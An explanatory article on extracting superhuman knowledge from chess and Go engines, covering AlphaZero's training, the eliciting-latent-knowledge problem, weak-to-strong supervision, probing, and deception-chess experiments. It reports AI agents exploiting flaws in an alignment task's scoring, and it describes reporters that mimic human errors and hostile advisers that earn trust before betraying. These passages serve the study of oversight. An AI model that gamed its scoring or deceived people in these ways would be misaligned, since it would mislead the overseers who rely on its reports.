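# Extracting superhuman knowledge from chess and Go engines

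## How game engines come to know things people do not

A chess or Go engine is a computer program that chooses a move from a given position. The best engines have long played better than any person. The turning point came in chess in 1997, when Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, and in Go in 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Some of the strongest programs since then learned by playing against themselves, with no human games to copy. What they learned is stored in millions of unlabelled numbers inside a neural network. Researchers have been trying to extract this knowledge, partly to help players and partly as practice for the harder task of finding out what other machines have learned that their users don't know.

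Four programs come up often in this work. AlphaZero, which DeepMind described in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone. DeepMind never released it, so most outside researchers study Leela Chess Zero (Leela or Lc0), an open-source recreation of AlphaZero for chess. Stockfish is an open-source chess engine from an older tradition of extremely fast search, and KataGo is an open-source Go engine similar in design to AlphaZero. As of 2026, the chess world still generally ranks Stockfish first, according to *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), but the gap is small. Versions of Leela with a new network beat Stockfish in the final of one major engine cup and won two other tournaments with around 40 entrants each.

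A July 2026 match gives a sense of the gap between Go engines and people. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one, but he had a two-stone handicap in his favor in every game, according to PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. A Chinese newspaper report, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), values that handicap at about 17 points and adds that Shin had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. Shin won the second game by 4.5 points and, according to 천's *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다* (2026), the third by 11.5. KataGo therefore made up roughly 12 and 5 points of the handicap in the two games it lost.

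### Learning from self-play

AlphaZero's neural network takes in a position and produces two outputs. The policy network gives a probability for each legal move. The value network gives a number between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win) that predicts the result of the game. These were two separate networks in AlphaGo, and the names are still used even though AlphaZero computes both outputs from one shared body.

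At the start of training the network's weights are random, so both outputs are noise. Training improves the network by combining it with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which explores possible continuations before each move. Lc0's *Alphazero Primer* describes the search as a loop. Starting from the current position, the search follows one move after another until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, which the network evaluates once. The search then passes the value back up the path, adding one to each move's visit count and updating its average value. (A good result for one player counts as a bad one for the other.) Then it starts again from the current position.

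The rule for picking which move to follow is where the two outputs meet. At each position the search takes the move with the highest score

$$Q + c \cdot P \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1+N}$$

where $Q$ is the average value found below that move so far, $P$ is the policy network's probability for it, $N$ is the number of visits it has had, $N_{\text{total}}$ is the number of visits to the position above it, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that look promising to the policy network and have had little attention. It shrinks as a move collects visits. Once the search has used up its budget, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

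A made-up example shows how this can overturn the policy network's first choice. There are three legal moves, A, B and C, with policy probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The constant $c$ is 1, untried moves have a $Q$ of 0, and the evaluation of the starting position counts as one visit. On the first visit the scores are just the probabilities, so the search tries A, and the value network rates the resulting position at +0.2. On the second visit A scores 0.62 and B 0.42, so the search tries A again. It goes one move deeper, finds a strong reply by the opponent, and gets −0.4. A's average falls to −0.1 and its score to 0.25, while B's score rises to 0.52. The third visit goes to B, which returns +0.3. If B keeps returning +0.3 and A keeps returning −0.4, the search chooses B through the seventh visit, tries A on the eighth, and returns to B on the ninth.

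| Move | Policy probability | Visits after ten rounds | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 3 | −0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 7 | +0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | none |

The engine plays B without ever searching C, which could in principle be the best move. To limit this problem, AlphaZero adds random noise to the move probabilities at the top of the search tree during self-play.

What turns this from a way of playing into a way of learning is the training target. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, have the system play whole games against itself, with a search at every move, and then adjust the weights to reduce

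$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here $v$ is the value network's prediction and $z$ is the actual result of the game, while $p_a$ is the policy network's probability for move $a$ and $\pi_a$ is that move's share of the search's visits. In the example the visit shares are 0.3, 0.7 and 0. With the original probabilities the second term comes to about 1.00, and it would reach its minimum of 0.61 if the policy network gave exactly those shares. Training therefore pushes probability from A to B. Next time, in a similar position, the policy network leans towards B before any search has happened, and the search can spend its visits looking further ahead.

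For chess, DeepMind ran this loop on thousands of specialised chips for nine hours, covering 44 million games with 800 rounds of search per move. AlphaZero then played 100 games against the 2016 version of Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing the rest. It examined about 80 thousand positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

### Measuring strength and looking inside

Players and engines alike get ratings on the Elo scale, on which the difference between two ratings predicts the score. A player rated $d$ points above an opponent can expect to score

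$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

per game, so a lead of 200 points means about 75%. Human ratings run from roughly 500 to 3,000, Monroe and colleagues note, though the exact figures depend on who is in the pool. This makes it risky to compare an engine's rating in one tournament with a person's rating somewhere else.

Ratings are very useful for comparing players within a single pool. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tested AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor in Go, with and without its search. With search it rated 5,185. The network alone, playing whatever move its policy output ranked highest, rated 3,055. That is slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015 (3,144) and well below the one that beat Lee Sedol (3,739). The network alone was a very strong player, but it was overwhelmingly superior only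 when combined with search. Chess networks without search can reach grandmaster level, which is also impressive but not far beyond people. This matters for finding superhuman knowledge because most attempts to extract it study the network, which is much weaker without search.

A network is made of layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones, called activations. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines a Leela network with 15 layers. For one position, each layer produces 768 activations for each of the 64 squares, or 49,152 in total. The network's output contains only move probabilities and a forecast of the result, so researchers can search the activations for any information about the position that the output does not show.

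Many of the experiments also refer to the principal variation, the line of best play for both sides from a given position. Following the most-visited move at every step of a search tree gives an approximation of it. In a chess puzzle, it is the solution and the opponent's best replies.

### Three ways to be better than people

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) distinguish three possible sources of superhuman strength. The machine might calculate more than a person can, reason in new ways with ideas people already have, or use ideas people lack. If its strength came only from calculation, people would have little to learn from it.

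The match with Stockfish is some evidence that AlphaZero's strength does not come from calculation alone. AlphaZero won while examining nearly 900 times fewer positions, so it must have been choosing or judging them better. Each of its evaluations involves far more arithmetic than one of Stockfish's did, however, so it calculated less only in the number of positions it examined. Its better judgement could still come entirely from weighing familiar ideas more accurately than any grandmaster does.

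The best-known case is AlphaGo's move 37, in the second game against Lee Sedol. Almost all the commentators agreed that no human would play it. Lee took more than 12 minutes to answer, lost the game, and later called the program creative. DeepMind's engineers found an estimated 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would have chosen the move. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, explains that this estimate came from a policy network trained to imitate about 30 million moves by strong players on a Go server. On positions held back from training, that network picked the expert's move 57% of the time (Silver, 2016). The 1 in 10,000 is therefore an estimate of how likely a person was to play the move, not a measure of AlphaGo's confidence in it.

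The same imitation network also suggested moves for AlphaGo's search to consider. So the most human part of the program had all but ruled the move out, and the search and the value network overruled it. That is compatible with all three sources:

- AlphaGo may have read the game out far enough to see the stone pay off, in which case move 37 was a feat of calculation.
- The move was a shoulder hit, a standard way of pressing on an enemy stone, played one line higher than custom allowed. On this view a known idea turned up in an unusual place.
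- The value network had learned from games that AlphaGo played against itself, and it may have picked up on some feature of the resulting positions that no player had noticed.

The game record is not enough to determine which of these is right. That would require knowing at least how the value network rated the position immediately after the move, without search, and what in its activations produced that rating.

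Self-play further blurs the line between intuition and calculation, because the policy network learns to reproduce the results of search. A move that takes 800 rounds of calculation to find in one generation can become the move the network favors before any search in the next. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the search as an operator that improves the policy. A trained network's intuition is largely compressed calculation from earlier searches, and whether it contains anything one would call an idea is an empirical question.

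Schut and colleagues write $M$ for the machine's knowledge and $H$ for human knowledge, counting both concepts and the abilities that go with them. The overlap $M \cap H$ is shared knowledge, $H - M$ is human-only knowledge, and $M - H$ is machine-only knowledge. They put move 37 in $M - H$. Their definition of superhuman knowledge includes both new ideas and new uses of old ones, so the move belongs there in either case, but not if it was only calculation.

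AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, yet it arrived at standard corner sequences that professionals play, which puts them in the overlap between $M$ and $H$. It later came to prefer corner variations that were previously unknown, and those were in $M - H$ at the time. Once professionals study such a variation and start to play it, it is no longer known only to the machine. AlphaGo Zero also learned some things in a different order from people. Ladders, capturing sequences that can run right across the board, are among the first things a beginner learns, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training. Schut and colleagues later measured how engine games differ from human ones inside AlphaZero's network.

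### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

An engine outputs its chosen move and its estimate of the result. Anything else it worked out and used to produce them is latent knowledge, which is information that a model uses internally but does not output. The term comes from AI safety. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, including when people cannot check the answer. This problem is usually abbreviated as ELK.

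Their example is a vault that guards a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's locks and devices, and people watch the room through a camera. The system uses a predictor, a network trained to forecast what the camera will show after any given sequence of actions, to search for actions whose forecast footage looks good to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might keep the diamond safe, while another might let a thief take it and leave a convincing picture in front of the lens, and the footage would look the same. But to forecast the footage correctly when there is a theft, the predictor must somehow have taken the picture into account, so the information that the diamond is gone should be somewhere inside it.

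The natural remedy is to train an extra output, which Christiano and colleagues call the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal computation. People can supply correct answers only for cases they understand, so the training data contains only those cases. But two quite different reporters would do equally well on them.

The honest reporter (the "direct translator" in ARC's report) converts what the predictor has computed into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the honest reporter finds the diamond's coordinates and checks whether they lie inside the vault. The human simulator ignores most of this and answers with what a person looking at the footage and the actions would believe. Both answer yes when the diamond is safely on its pedestal and no when a clumsy thief carries it off in full view.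 They differ only when the theft is too clever for people to detect, in which case the honest reporter answers no and the human simulator answers yes. No such case can be in the training data with a reliable label, so training does not directly favour the honest reporter. It may even favour the simulator, which scores better by reproducing the labellers' mistakes.

ARC limited the problem to questions whose meaning is clear. In the discussion under ARC's announcement of the report, Cotra explained that the method of theft could be beyond human comprehension, so long as people can understand that the diamond is no longer in the room. Chess has questions of that kind. "Does White win after this move?" has a definite meaning even to a player who could never work out the answer. But the true answer to "Why is this move good?" may depend on a concept in $M - H$ for which there is no human word,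 in which case even a perfectly honest reporter could not translate it. A board also has no camera to tamper with. People can see every piece but lack the ability to judge the position, and a long enough search can often supply that judgement, so several researchers have proposed posing ELK on a game board.

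## Asking a stronger player questions you cannot check

In the discussion under ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge, a reader suggested AlphaZero as a test case. The reader imagined training a version, AZELK, with a reasonable amount of extra computing power to explain why it chose a move or gave a position a certain value. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the report, agreed that this would be a fine model for many parts of the problem. But the system he went on to describe, unlike the reader's, never has to explain its moves.

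### Christiano's design for Go

Christiano would train a single system to play Go and to answer questions about positions, using answers supplied by people. He wanted those people to be weak players, around 10 kyu or below. (Amateur ranks in Go count down from about 30 kyu for a beginner to 1 kyu, so a 10-kyu player is a casual one who knows the basic tactics.) The experiment depends on the gap between the questioners and the machine, which experts would narrow. Christiano also preferred to ask about a single evaluation rather than a whole search, and he thought the problem was interesting only if the value network itself was much stronger than the questioners. It almost certainly is much stronger than a 10-kyu player, given that AlphaGo Zero's policy network could play at roughly professional level without any search, but it is much less clear that this holds against a top professional.

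The training data should include people's explanations and discussions of what Go terms mean, since nothing else connects the system's words to their ordinary meaning. That is also why the design covers only concepts people already have. If a questioner knows nothing about Go, AlphaZero may have no latent knowledge that means anything to them, and Christiano would not count it as a failure if the system told them nothing. He thought getting AlphaZero to teach such a person the principles of the game was a separate problem worth studying.

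The system would report the information it has about the board and any positions it examined in its search. Christiano did not expect it to explain why it chose a move, and he did not expect the method to expose an AlphaZero that someone had sabotaged by training it to play bad moves in certain circumstances. So AZELK could extract superhuman answers to human questions, but not the new concepts in $M - H$.

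The experiment would still fill a gap in ARC's work. Christiano and colleagues test each training method by looking for a conceivable case where it would produce a human simulator, and they reject the method if they find one, however unlikely. This test does not show what training would actually produce. Christiano wanted experiments to find out whether the simple method fails in practice and, if it does, to give researchers a concrete failure to work on. His main reservation was that board games may not have much latent structure; in Go, the only hidden facts are consequences of the rules.

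### One question about a group of stones

Go players constantly ask whether a group of stones is alive. Black captures a white group by occupying every empty point next to it. If the group surrounds two separate empty points, called eyes, Black can never fill both, so the group is safe. A group is alive if it survives best play by both sides, so "Is White's corner group alive?" has a definite answer.

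Suppose, for illustration, that the value network predicts the winner partly by computing how likely White is to own each point at the end of the game. An honest reporter would look up those probabilities for the corner and translate them into "alive" or "dead". A human simulator would work out what a 10-kyu player would think on seeing the stones. Here is how they might answer in three invented positions with Black to move:

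| White's corner group | Network's probability that White keeps the corner | 10-kyu player's answer | Honest reporter | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two solid eyes | 0.99 | Alive | Alive | Alive |
| One eye and no room for another | 0.02 | Dead | Dead | Dead |
| Two apparent eyes, one of which Black can destroy in nine moves | 0.04 | Alive | Dead | Alive |

Training on positions like the first two favours neither reporter. The third might never enter the training data, because the amateurs would leave out positions they felt unsure about. But weak players are sometimes sure of a wrong answer, and each such mistake in the training data favours the simulator. Using weak questioners, as Christiano prefers, makes the test more realistic but probably also makes these mistakes more common.

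An amateur Go player has one defence that the owner of the vault lacks, which is to check the answer about a group against the forecast of who will win. Say a white group has 12 stones and surrounds 4 empty points. Under Chinese rules a player scores one point for every point they occupy or surround, so the corner is worth 16 points to White if the group lives and 16 to Black if it dies, a swing of 32. If White would win by 10 points with the group alive, White loses by 22 with it dead. When the group is dead, the value network will forecast a win for Black while the human simulator outputs that the group is alive, and anyone who can count the score would notice the contradiction. This works because the value network learned from the results of games, not from the amateurs' answers. It would work badly for a small group, or on a board with several other unsettled fights that could account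 for the difference.

### When a search can settle the answer

Endgame tablebases record whether certain chess positions are won, lost or drawn with perfect play. A program builds one by working backwards from checkmate. It first marks every position in which the player to move is checkmated as lost. It then marks a position as won if any move leads to a lost position for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a won position for the opponent. The program repeats this step until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. The widely used Nalimov tablebase covers all endings with up to six pieces on the board, as Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) note in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*. Later tablebases cover up to seven.

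With more pieces than that, researchers must rely on a long search by a strong engine. The usual measure is centipawn loss, which is how much worse the engine rates a move than its own best move, in hundredths of a pawn. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) calls this measure imperfect, because nobody has solved chess, but robust when averaged over many positions. A deep search is therefore a good way to grade a large set of answers, but slightly less reliable for a single answer.

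But if a checker can settle a question, there is no need to elicit the answer. Someone who wants to know whether White wins a five-piece ending can look it up. Christiano made a similar point about Go. Many Go questions can be answered with a large amount of computing, or by a debate between two systems with a person as judge, and he was most worried about the questions that neither approach can answer. In chess, two debaters with enough time can play out the line they disagree about.

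It therefore makes sense to use a checker for testing the system. Researchers can withhold it from the people who supply the training answers, then use it to grade the system on positions those people could not judge. This would show which kind of reporter the training had produced, but only on questions with checkable answers. Trusting the system on other questions requires assuming that it behaves the same way there. A checker also can't settle questions whose terms are partly a matter of convention. A tablebase, for example, can determine who wins but not whether a king is "exposed".

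### A chess analyst trained on weak players

A proposal on the forum LessWrong, under the not entirely serious name "Eliciting Latent Chess Knowledge", asks for what Christiano left out. Its goal is an AI analyst that explains the reasons behind the moves of top engines and grandmasters as well as the best human analysts do. A system could get quite far by learning from the large amount of excellent analysis already online, so the proposal adds restrictions that make the task progressively harder:

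- Top players must rate the analysis as highly as the best human work, but the system may not train on analysis by anyone rated above some number $N$. It can still use a chess engine. Researchers then lower $N$.
- The engine may examine only $M$ positions for each move of the game under discussion. Researchers then lower $M$.
- The same training process must also produce a world-class analyst for another game, such as Go or Othello, without any substantial changes.

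Lowering $N$ recreates the situation in AZELK. With $N$ at 1,500, for example, the system would learn from club players what an explanation is and would then have to satisfy grandmasters. Lowering $M$ stops the system from relying on search to understand the position.

The proposal acknowledges that it is hard to reward a system for giving the reason a move was played without also rewarding it for giving the reason a person would offer. Exploring the game tree helps, because it can show that a supposed threat does not exist. But a claim can be true of the position without having influenced the engine's choice. Grandmasters who rate the analysis will presumably favour explanations that make sense to them, which a human simulator provides. An analyst that passed this test would be very useful to players, but passing would be fairly weak evidence that it was reporting the engine's reasons. Christiano's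 narrower questions avoid this problem.

### Weak teachers and chess puzzles

The closest thing to a large test of the AZELK idea came from OpenAI, which used a weak language model in place of the weak human. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tried this on chess puzzles, 22 language tasks and predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. They hoped that a strong model trained on a weak model's answers would not simply copy them, because it could already do the task and the answers only had to show which task was wanted.

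The puzzles came from the website Lichess. The models saw each one as a list of the moves leading up to the position and had to produce the first move of the solution. The experiment had three steps:

1. Train a small model on 50,000 puzzles with correct solutions. This is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher answer another 50,000 puzzles, and train a larger model, the student, on those answers, mistakes included.
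3. Train a second copy of the larger model on correct solutions, to see how well it can do. This is the ceiling.

All three then face 5,000 new puzzles. Burns and colleagues summarise the outcome as the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

In a hypothetical example, if the teacher solved 20% of the puzzles, the student solved 36%, and the ceiling was 60%, the student would have recovered 0.4 of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student that only copied its teacher would recover none of it.

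In chess, the student could recover more than 40% of the gap when the teacher was only a little smaller, but almost nothing with the smallest teachers. For any given teacher, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap, whereas on the language tasks they recovered a larger share. The chess trend is discouraging if the aim is for people to supervise systems far more capable than they are.

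Burns and colleagues got better results by taking smaller steps. The weak model taught a slightly larger one, which taught a larger one still, which taught the final student, with 50,000 new puzzles at each step. Accuracy then kept rising with the size of the student, whereas it had levelled off without the intermediate models. The same method helped little on the language tasks and not at all with predicting people's preferences.

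A comparison in the paper's appendix matters more for latent knowledge. The large models had seen chess games in their original training, so they could solve some puzzles without any extra training. Some students with very weak teachers did worse than the same model had done before the teaching. In those cases the teaching elicited nothing and hid some of what the model could already do. PGR can't show this because it compares the student with its teacher, not with the model before teaching.

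The students also agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have been copying some of the mistakes. This is a mild form of the human simulator. Larger students copied less, perhaps because a weak model's errors are hard for a strong model to predict. Burns and colleagues warn that this may make their results too optimistic, because future models will have been trained on an enormous amount of human writing and may imitate human errors very easily. They also worry that the students had already seen good play, since the original training data included games by players rated 1,800 and above. A superhuman system's best knowledge may never have appeared in its training data.

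A network trained purely by self-play learns without any human games, so it would have to learn to imitate an amateur from the training answers alone. That should make it less likely to become a human simulator. But none of its knowledge was ever in human form, which should make honest translation harder. The OpenAI experiment tested neither prediction, and its largest student, GPT-4, was not a superhuman chess player.

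A student can also beat its teachers by averaging out their errors, which *Transcendence* (2024) connects to majority voting. Suppose that each of many players finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of several different bad moves. A model that learns to imitate them all, and then always plays the most common move, will be right every time without any knowledge beyond what its teachers had between them. This explanation fits OpenAI's setup less well, because all the labels came from one teacher whose errors may have been consistent. Still, a student could average out some of that teacher's errors across similar positions, so a positive PGR does not prove that the student drew on knowledge of its own.

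Later work got much better numbers on Lichess puzzles by choosing which of the teacher's answers to use. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, train a small network to predict from the teacher's activations whether the teacher's answer is correct. They then train the student only on the answers this network rates most highly, about 95% of which are right. The percentages below are the shares of test puzzles solved in two of their comparisons:

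| Teacher and student | Teacher | Student, random answers from teacher | Student, selected answers | Student, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, 1 billion and 13 billion parameters | 28.5 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters | 6.9 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues report that selection recovered 76% of the possible improvement for the OLMo2 student and 110% for the Qwen3 student. They measure improvement from the untrained student's score, which was 0% under their test conditions. OpenAI's formula measures it from the teacher's score, and by that formula the OLMo2 student recovered 50% with selection and 38% without it.

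The Qwen3 row is odder, because a teacher that solved 7% of the puzzles produced a student that solved 38% even without selection, nearly as many as a student trained on correct answers. The teacher's answers are very unlikely to have contained enough chess knowledge to explain this. More likely, the student learned from them what kind of answer to give and relied on chess knowledge it already had, which is roughly what elicitation means.

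The student did better with selection than with correct answers. One reason is that selection favoured easier puzzles, although matching the difficulty alone did not help the larger students. Another is that some of the teacher's supposedly wrong moves were better than the listed solutions, according to Stockfish, but this effect was small. Replacing the teacher's moves with the listed ones lowered the student's score only from 44.1% to 43.6%. A chain of students, each teaching the next, reached 48.2% with selection and 39.1% without it, so small steps alone added just one point to the 38.1% from direct teaching.

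However, the selecting network must be trained on puzzles with known solutions. In the chess experiment, these came from the same collection as the puzzles the student trained on. A person questioning a superhuman system would have solutions only for the easy cases, so the selecting network would have to generalize from those to the hard ones.

High scores on this kind of test can also be unreliable. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a 2026 experiment on chat data, not chess, in which two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in seven days and a team of Claude agents reached 97% after five more days. Anthropic also found that the agents exploited flaws in the scoring that the researchers had not anticipated. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the improvement did not carry over to a production model.

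### Advisers who may be lying

A human simulator misleads people only because training rewarded it for agreeing with them. Miller and colleagues consider the worse case of an adviser built to make its listener lose. They propose building two kinds of chess oracle, meaning an AI that can only send messages. One would be built to help the player win and the other to make the player lose. Both would be far stronger than the player, who would know the odds of getting each kind but not which one is advising them.

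All the participants would be machines at first, so that they could learn from millions of games, and people could later replace the machine player. To show whether the advice has any effect, the player would choose a move before hearing from the oracle and could then only keep that move or switch to a suggested one. The experiment would mainly measure how high the chance of a friendly oracle must be before it is worth listening to. Miller and colleagues would be more worried if the player ignored any oracle with less than a 40% chance of being friendly than if the threshold were 20%.

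Following advice that is probably hostile can still improve a player's chances. If a prize is behind one of $N$ doors and the player has no idea which, a guess finds it with probability $1/N$. Following an oracle that is friendly with probability $p$ finds it with probability $p$, so the player should listen whenever $p > 1/N$. With ten doors and a 20% chance that the oracle is friendly, listening doubles the player's chances. A chess player in a hopeless position is in a similar situation, so Miller and colleagues would track the player's estimated winning chances to identify such positions.

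Whether an oracle can earn trust depends on what is at stake later. In another of their games, the player opens two doors in turn and gets the oracle's advice before each. One door hides a large prize and another a small one. A friendly oracle can prove itself by pointing to the large prize first, because a hostile one would never want to give that away. In a second version, there is also a door with a trap that goes off only if the player opens it second, and the trap loses the player more than the large prize is worth. A hostile oracle will now give up the prize to be trusted about the second door, so good advice on the first no longer proves that the oracle is friendly. Chess is much closer to the game with the trap, since one blunder can ruin a position built up over thirty good moves.

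A friendly oracle's best move may also look like sabotage, because perfect play often looks strange to people, even in endings with only a few pieces. The oracle might have to recommend a slightly worse move that the player can recognise as good.

In 2023 a few LessWrong users played a version of this game with people as the advisers. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game. Zane advised the player, Alex, honestly, while two other advisers, Adam and aphyer, tried to make Alex lose. Alex knew that two of the three advisers were lying. Alex was rated very roughly 800 to 900 and the advisers up to about 1,600. The opponent was a chess program that Zane estimated at 1,200 to 1,300.

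Alex won, but thought there was a 70% chance that aphyer was the honest adviser. A random guess would have given aphyer a one in three chance, so two and a half hours of discussion had left Alex worse informed about the advisers. Aphyer had planned to give good advice until Alex trusted him and then betray him, but the opponent's game collapsed too early for that. He did talk Alex out of a queen move that Zane supported, by inventing a worry that the queen might get trapped. An engine later showed that the queen could in fact have been trapped. Near the end, Zane recommended a pawn advance that he thought would win simply, but the others rejected it because it looked suspicious.

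Alex had mostly tried to judge the moves rather than the advisers, avoiding anything that looked risky, and he thought the advice had led to better moves than he would have found alone. This approach worked when the gap in skill was modest. In the second game, the player, Max, was new to chess, and his three advisers were rated around 1,900 on Chess.com. Max correctly identified one liar and was sure of it. When he learned there were two, he picked out the other with 90% confidence, but he still lost the game. Short of time, he followed a liar's suggestion to take a rook and lost his queen, although the honest adviser had called the move a horrible blunder.

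So the player who misjudged his advisers won, while the one who judged them correctly lost. The advisers could hardly discuss anything more than a move or two ahead with a beginner, so they had to argue from general principles, and a liar can do that as convincingly as an honest expert. Max also misread chess notation and played at least one move by mistake. Some commenters thought this spoiled the experiment, but another replied that people who rely on expert machines will be confused in similar ways. Zane organised only these two games, and the advisers were ordinary club players, so the games can't show much about superhuman deception. They do illustrate that spotting a liar and spotting a bad move are separate skills, and that a player needs the second skill when a bad move comes up.

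### Looking inside instead of asking

In all of these designs, a machine or an expert produces an answer and a weaker player has to decide whether to believe it. Chris Olah, who is known for research on how neural networks work internally, has suggested an approach that doesn't rely on such answers. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) gives Hubinger's understanding of this approach, called microscope AI. People would train a model to predict some part of the world, examine its internals to find out what it had learned, and then use that knowledge themselves. Olah compares an oracle to Google Translate, and a microscope to an interface to all the knowledge of language that Google Translate contains but never displays.

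Olah did not expect studying a model and then acting on the findings to compete with AI systems that act for themselves, because it is slow. That matters little in chess and Go, where the engines already exist, nobody needs this approach to win games, and players would be glad to have the knowledge for its own sake.

His other doubt is more serious here. Olah thought that networks become easier to understand as they improve, because weak ones lack the capacity to form clear concepts. But he guessed that this would stop at around human level, after which the concepts would still be crisp but increasingly alien. Hubinger was more hopeful that people could understand these concepts with help from AI systems. A chess network without search plays at about grandmaster level, so if Olah's guess is right, a strong player should recognise many of its concepts.

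Examining an engine's activations directly also avoids the need for a reporter, which could learn to please its questioners. People still have to judge what a pattern of activations means. The easiest patterns to check match something a player can already name, such as a threat of checkmate or an extra bishop.

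## Testing whether the network holds concepts people already have

Chess programmers have written exact rules for many concepts players talk about, such as whether a rook controls an open file or how freely a side's pieces can move. Researchers can therefore test whether a network's activations contain each concept. Their main tool is the probe, a small model that learns to predict a concept from a single layer's activations.

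### How probing works

Suppose the concept is "the player to move can capture the opponent's queen". Probing for it takes five steps:

1. Apply the rule to a large collection of positions, and label each position 1 if the capture is possible and 0 if it isn't.
2. Feed each position through the network and record the activations at one layer. The network's own weights stay fixed.
3. Fit a linear model, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, to predict the labels.
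4. Test this model on positions that played no part in the fitting.
5. Repeat for the other layers, and for copies of the network saved at different points in its training.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, ran this procedure on AlphaZero. Their probes minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(g(z_n)-c_n\big)^2+\lambda\Big(|b|+\sum_i|w_i|\Big)$$

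where $z_n$ is the list of activations for position $n$, $c_n$ is its label, and $g(z)=w\cdot z+b$ is the probe's prediction. (For yes-or-no concepts, the probe also squeezes this number into the range from 0 to 1.) The second term pushes most of the weights to zero. Each of AlphaZero's 20 layers produces 16,384 activations, and without the penalty a probe could match its training labels partly by coincidence.

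For concepts that come as a number, the score is

$$r^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_m \big(c_m-g(z_m)\big)^2}{\sum_m \big(c_m-\bar{c}\big)^2}$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the average label. Say four test positions have mobility scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the probe predicts 3, 4, 5 and 8. Its squared errors add up to 2. Predicting the average every time would have given 20, so $r^2$ is 0.9. For yes-or-no concepts, McGrath and colleagues use equal numbers of each answer and rescale the accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1. A probe that is right 80% of the time scores 0.6.

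The probe has to be simple because the board already contains the answer to every one of these questions. A powerful enough probe could work out the concept from the positions of the pieces, so we would learn nothing about the network from its success. A linear probe can compute very little itself. If it fails on the raw board but succeeds at layer 10, the layers in between must have done most of the computation. They have made the information about the position easier to extract, without adding any.

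A probe is a very basic version of ARC's reporter, and it is unlikely to become a human simulator because it computes so little. But probing with programmed rules avoids the hard part of ELK. The rule labels every position correctly by definition, so these experiments can't show whether a probe fitted to easy cases would still reflect what the network knows in cases that people can't label.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

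McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero from scratch for a million steps, saving copies along the way. They took positions from 100,000 human games, using up to 100,000 positions to fit each probe and, for most concepts, another 30,000 to test it. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues' *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), a longer first version of the paper, lists the concepts. The researchers took 93 of them from Stockfish 8, which evaluated positions with hand-written formulas. These include scores for material, mobility, king safety and threats. The researchers programmed another 116, most of them more specific, such as whether a knight is attacking two more valuable pieces at once.

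Stockfish's overall score for a position is probably the most complex concept on the list. Probes could predict very little of it until after 16,000 training steps, when their predictions began to improve. From 64,000 steps, they reached an $r^2$ above 0.75 by layer 10. Many other concepts stayed hard to predict until about 32,000 steps, after which predictions improved quickly. Within the trained network, predictions typically improved over the first ten layers and then levelled off. A second training run from a different random start gave much the same results.

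Three baselines support the conclusion that AlphaZero learned these concepts. For most concepts, probes did badly on the raw board and on the untrained network's activations. Probes for random labels scored zero everywhere.

One of the yes-or-no concepts was whether the opponent could checkmate in one move if it were their turn. Accuracy on this concept kept rising throughout the network. Predicting it takes at least one move of look-ahead, and later researchers trained probes to predict moves further ahead.

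Accuracy was low even at its best for the number of a side's pawns on the same colour of square as its bishop, and it was close to zero throughout for a few concepts. A disproportionate number of these low-scoring concepts involved pawns. McGrath and colleagues suspect that their penalty on the probe's weights was the cause, because there are more pawns than other pieces and a probe needs more activations to track them. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks a concept.

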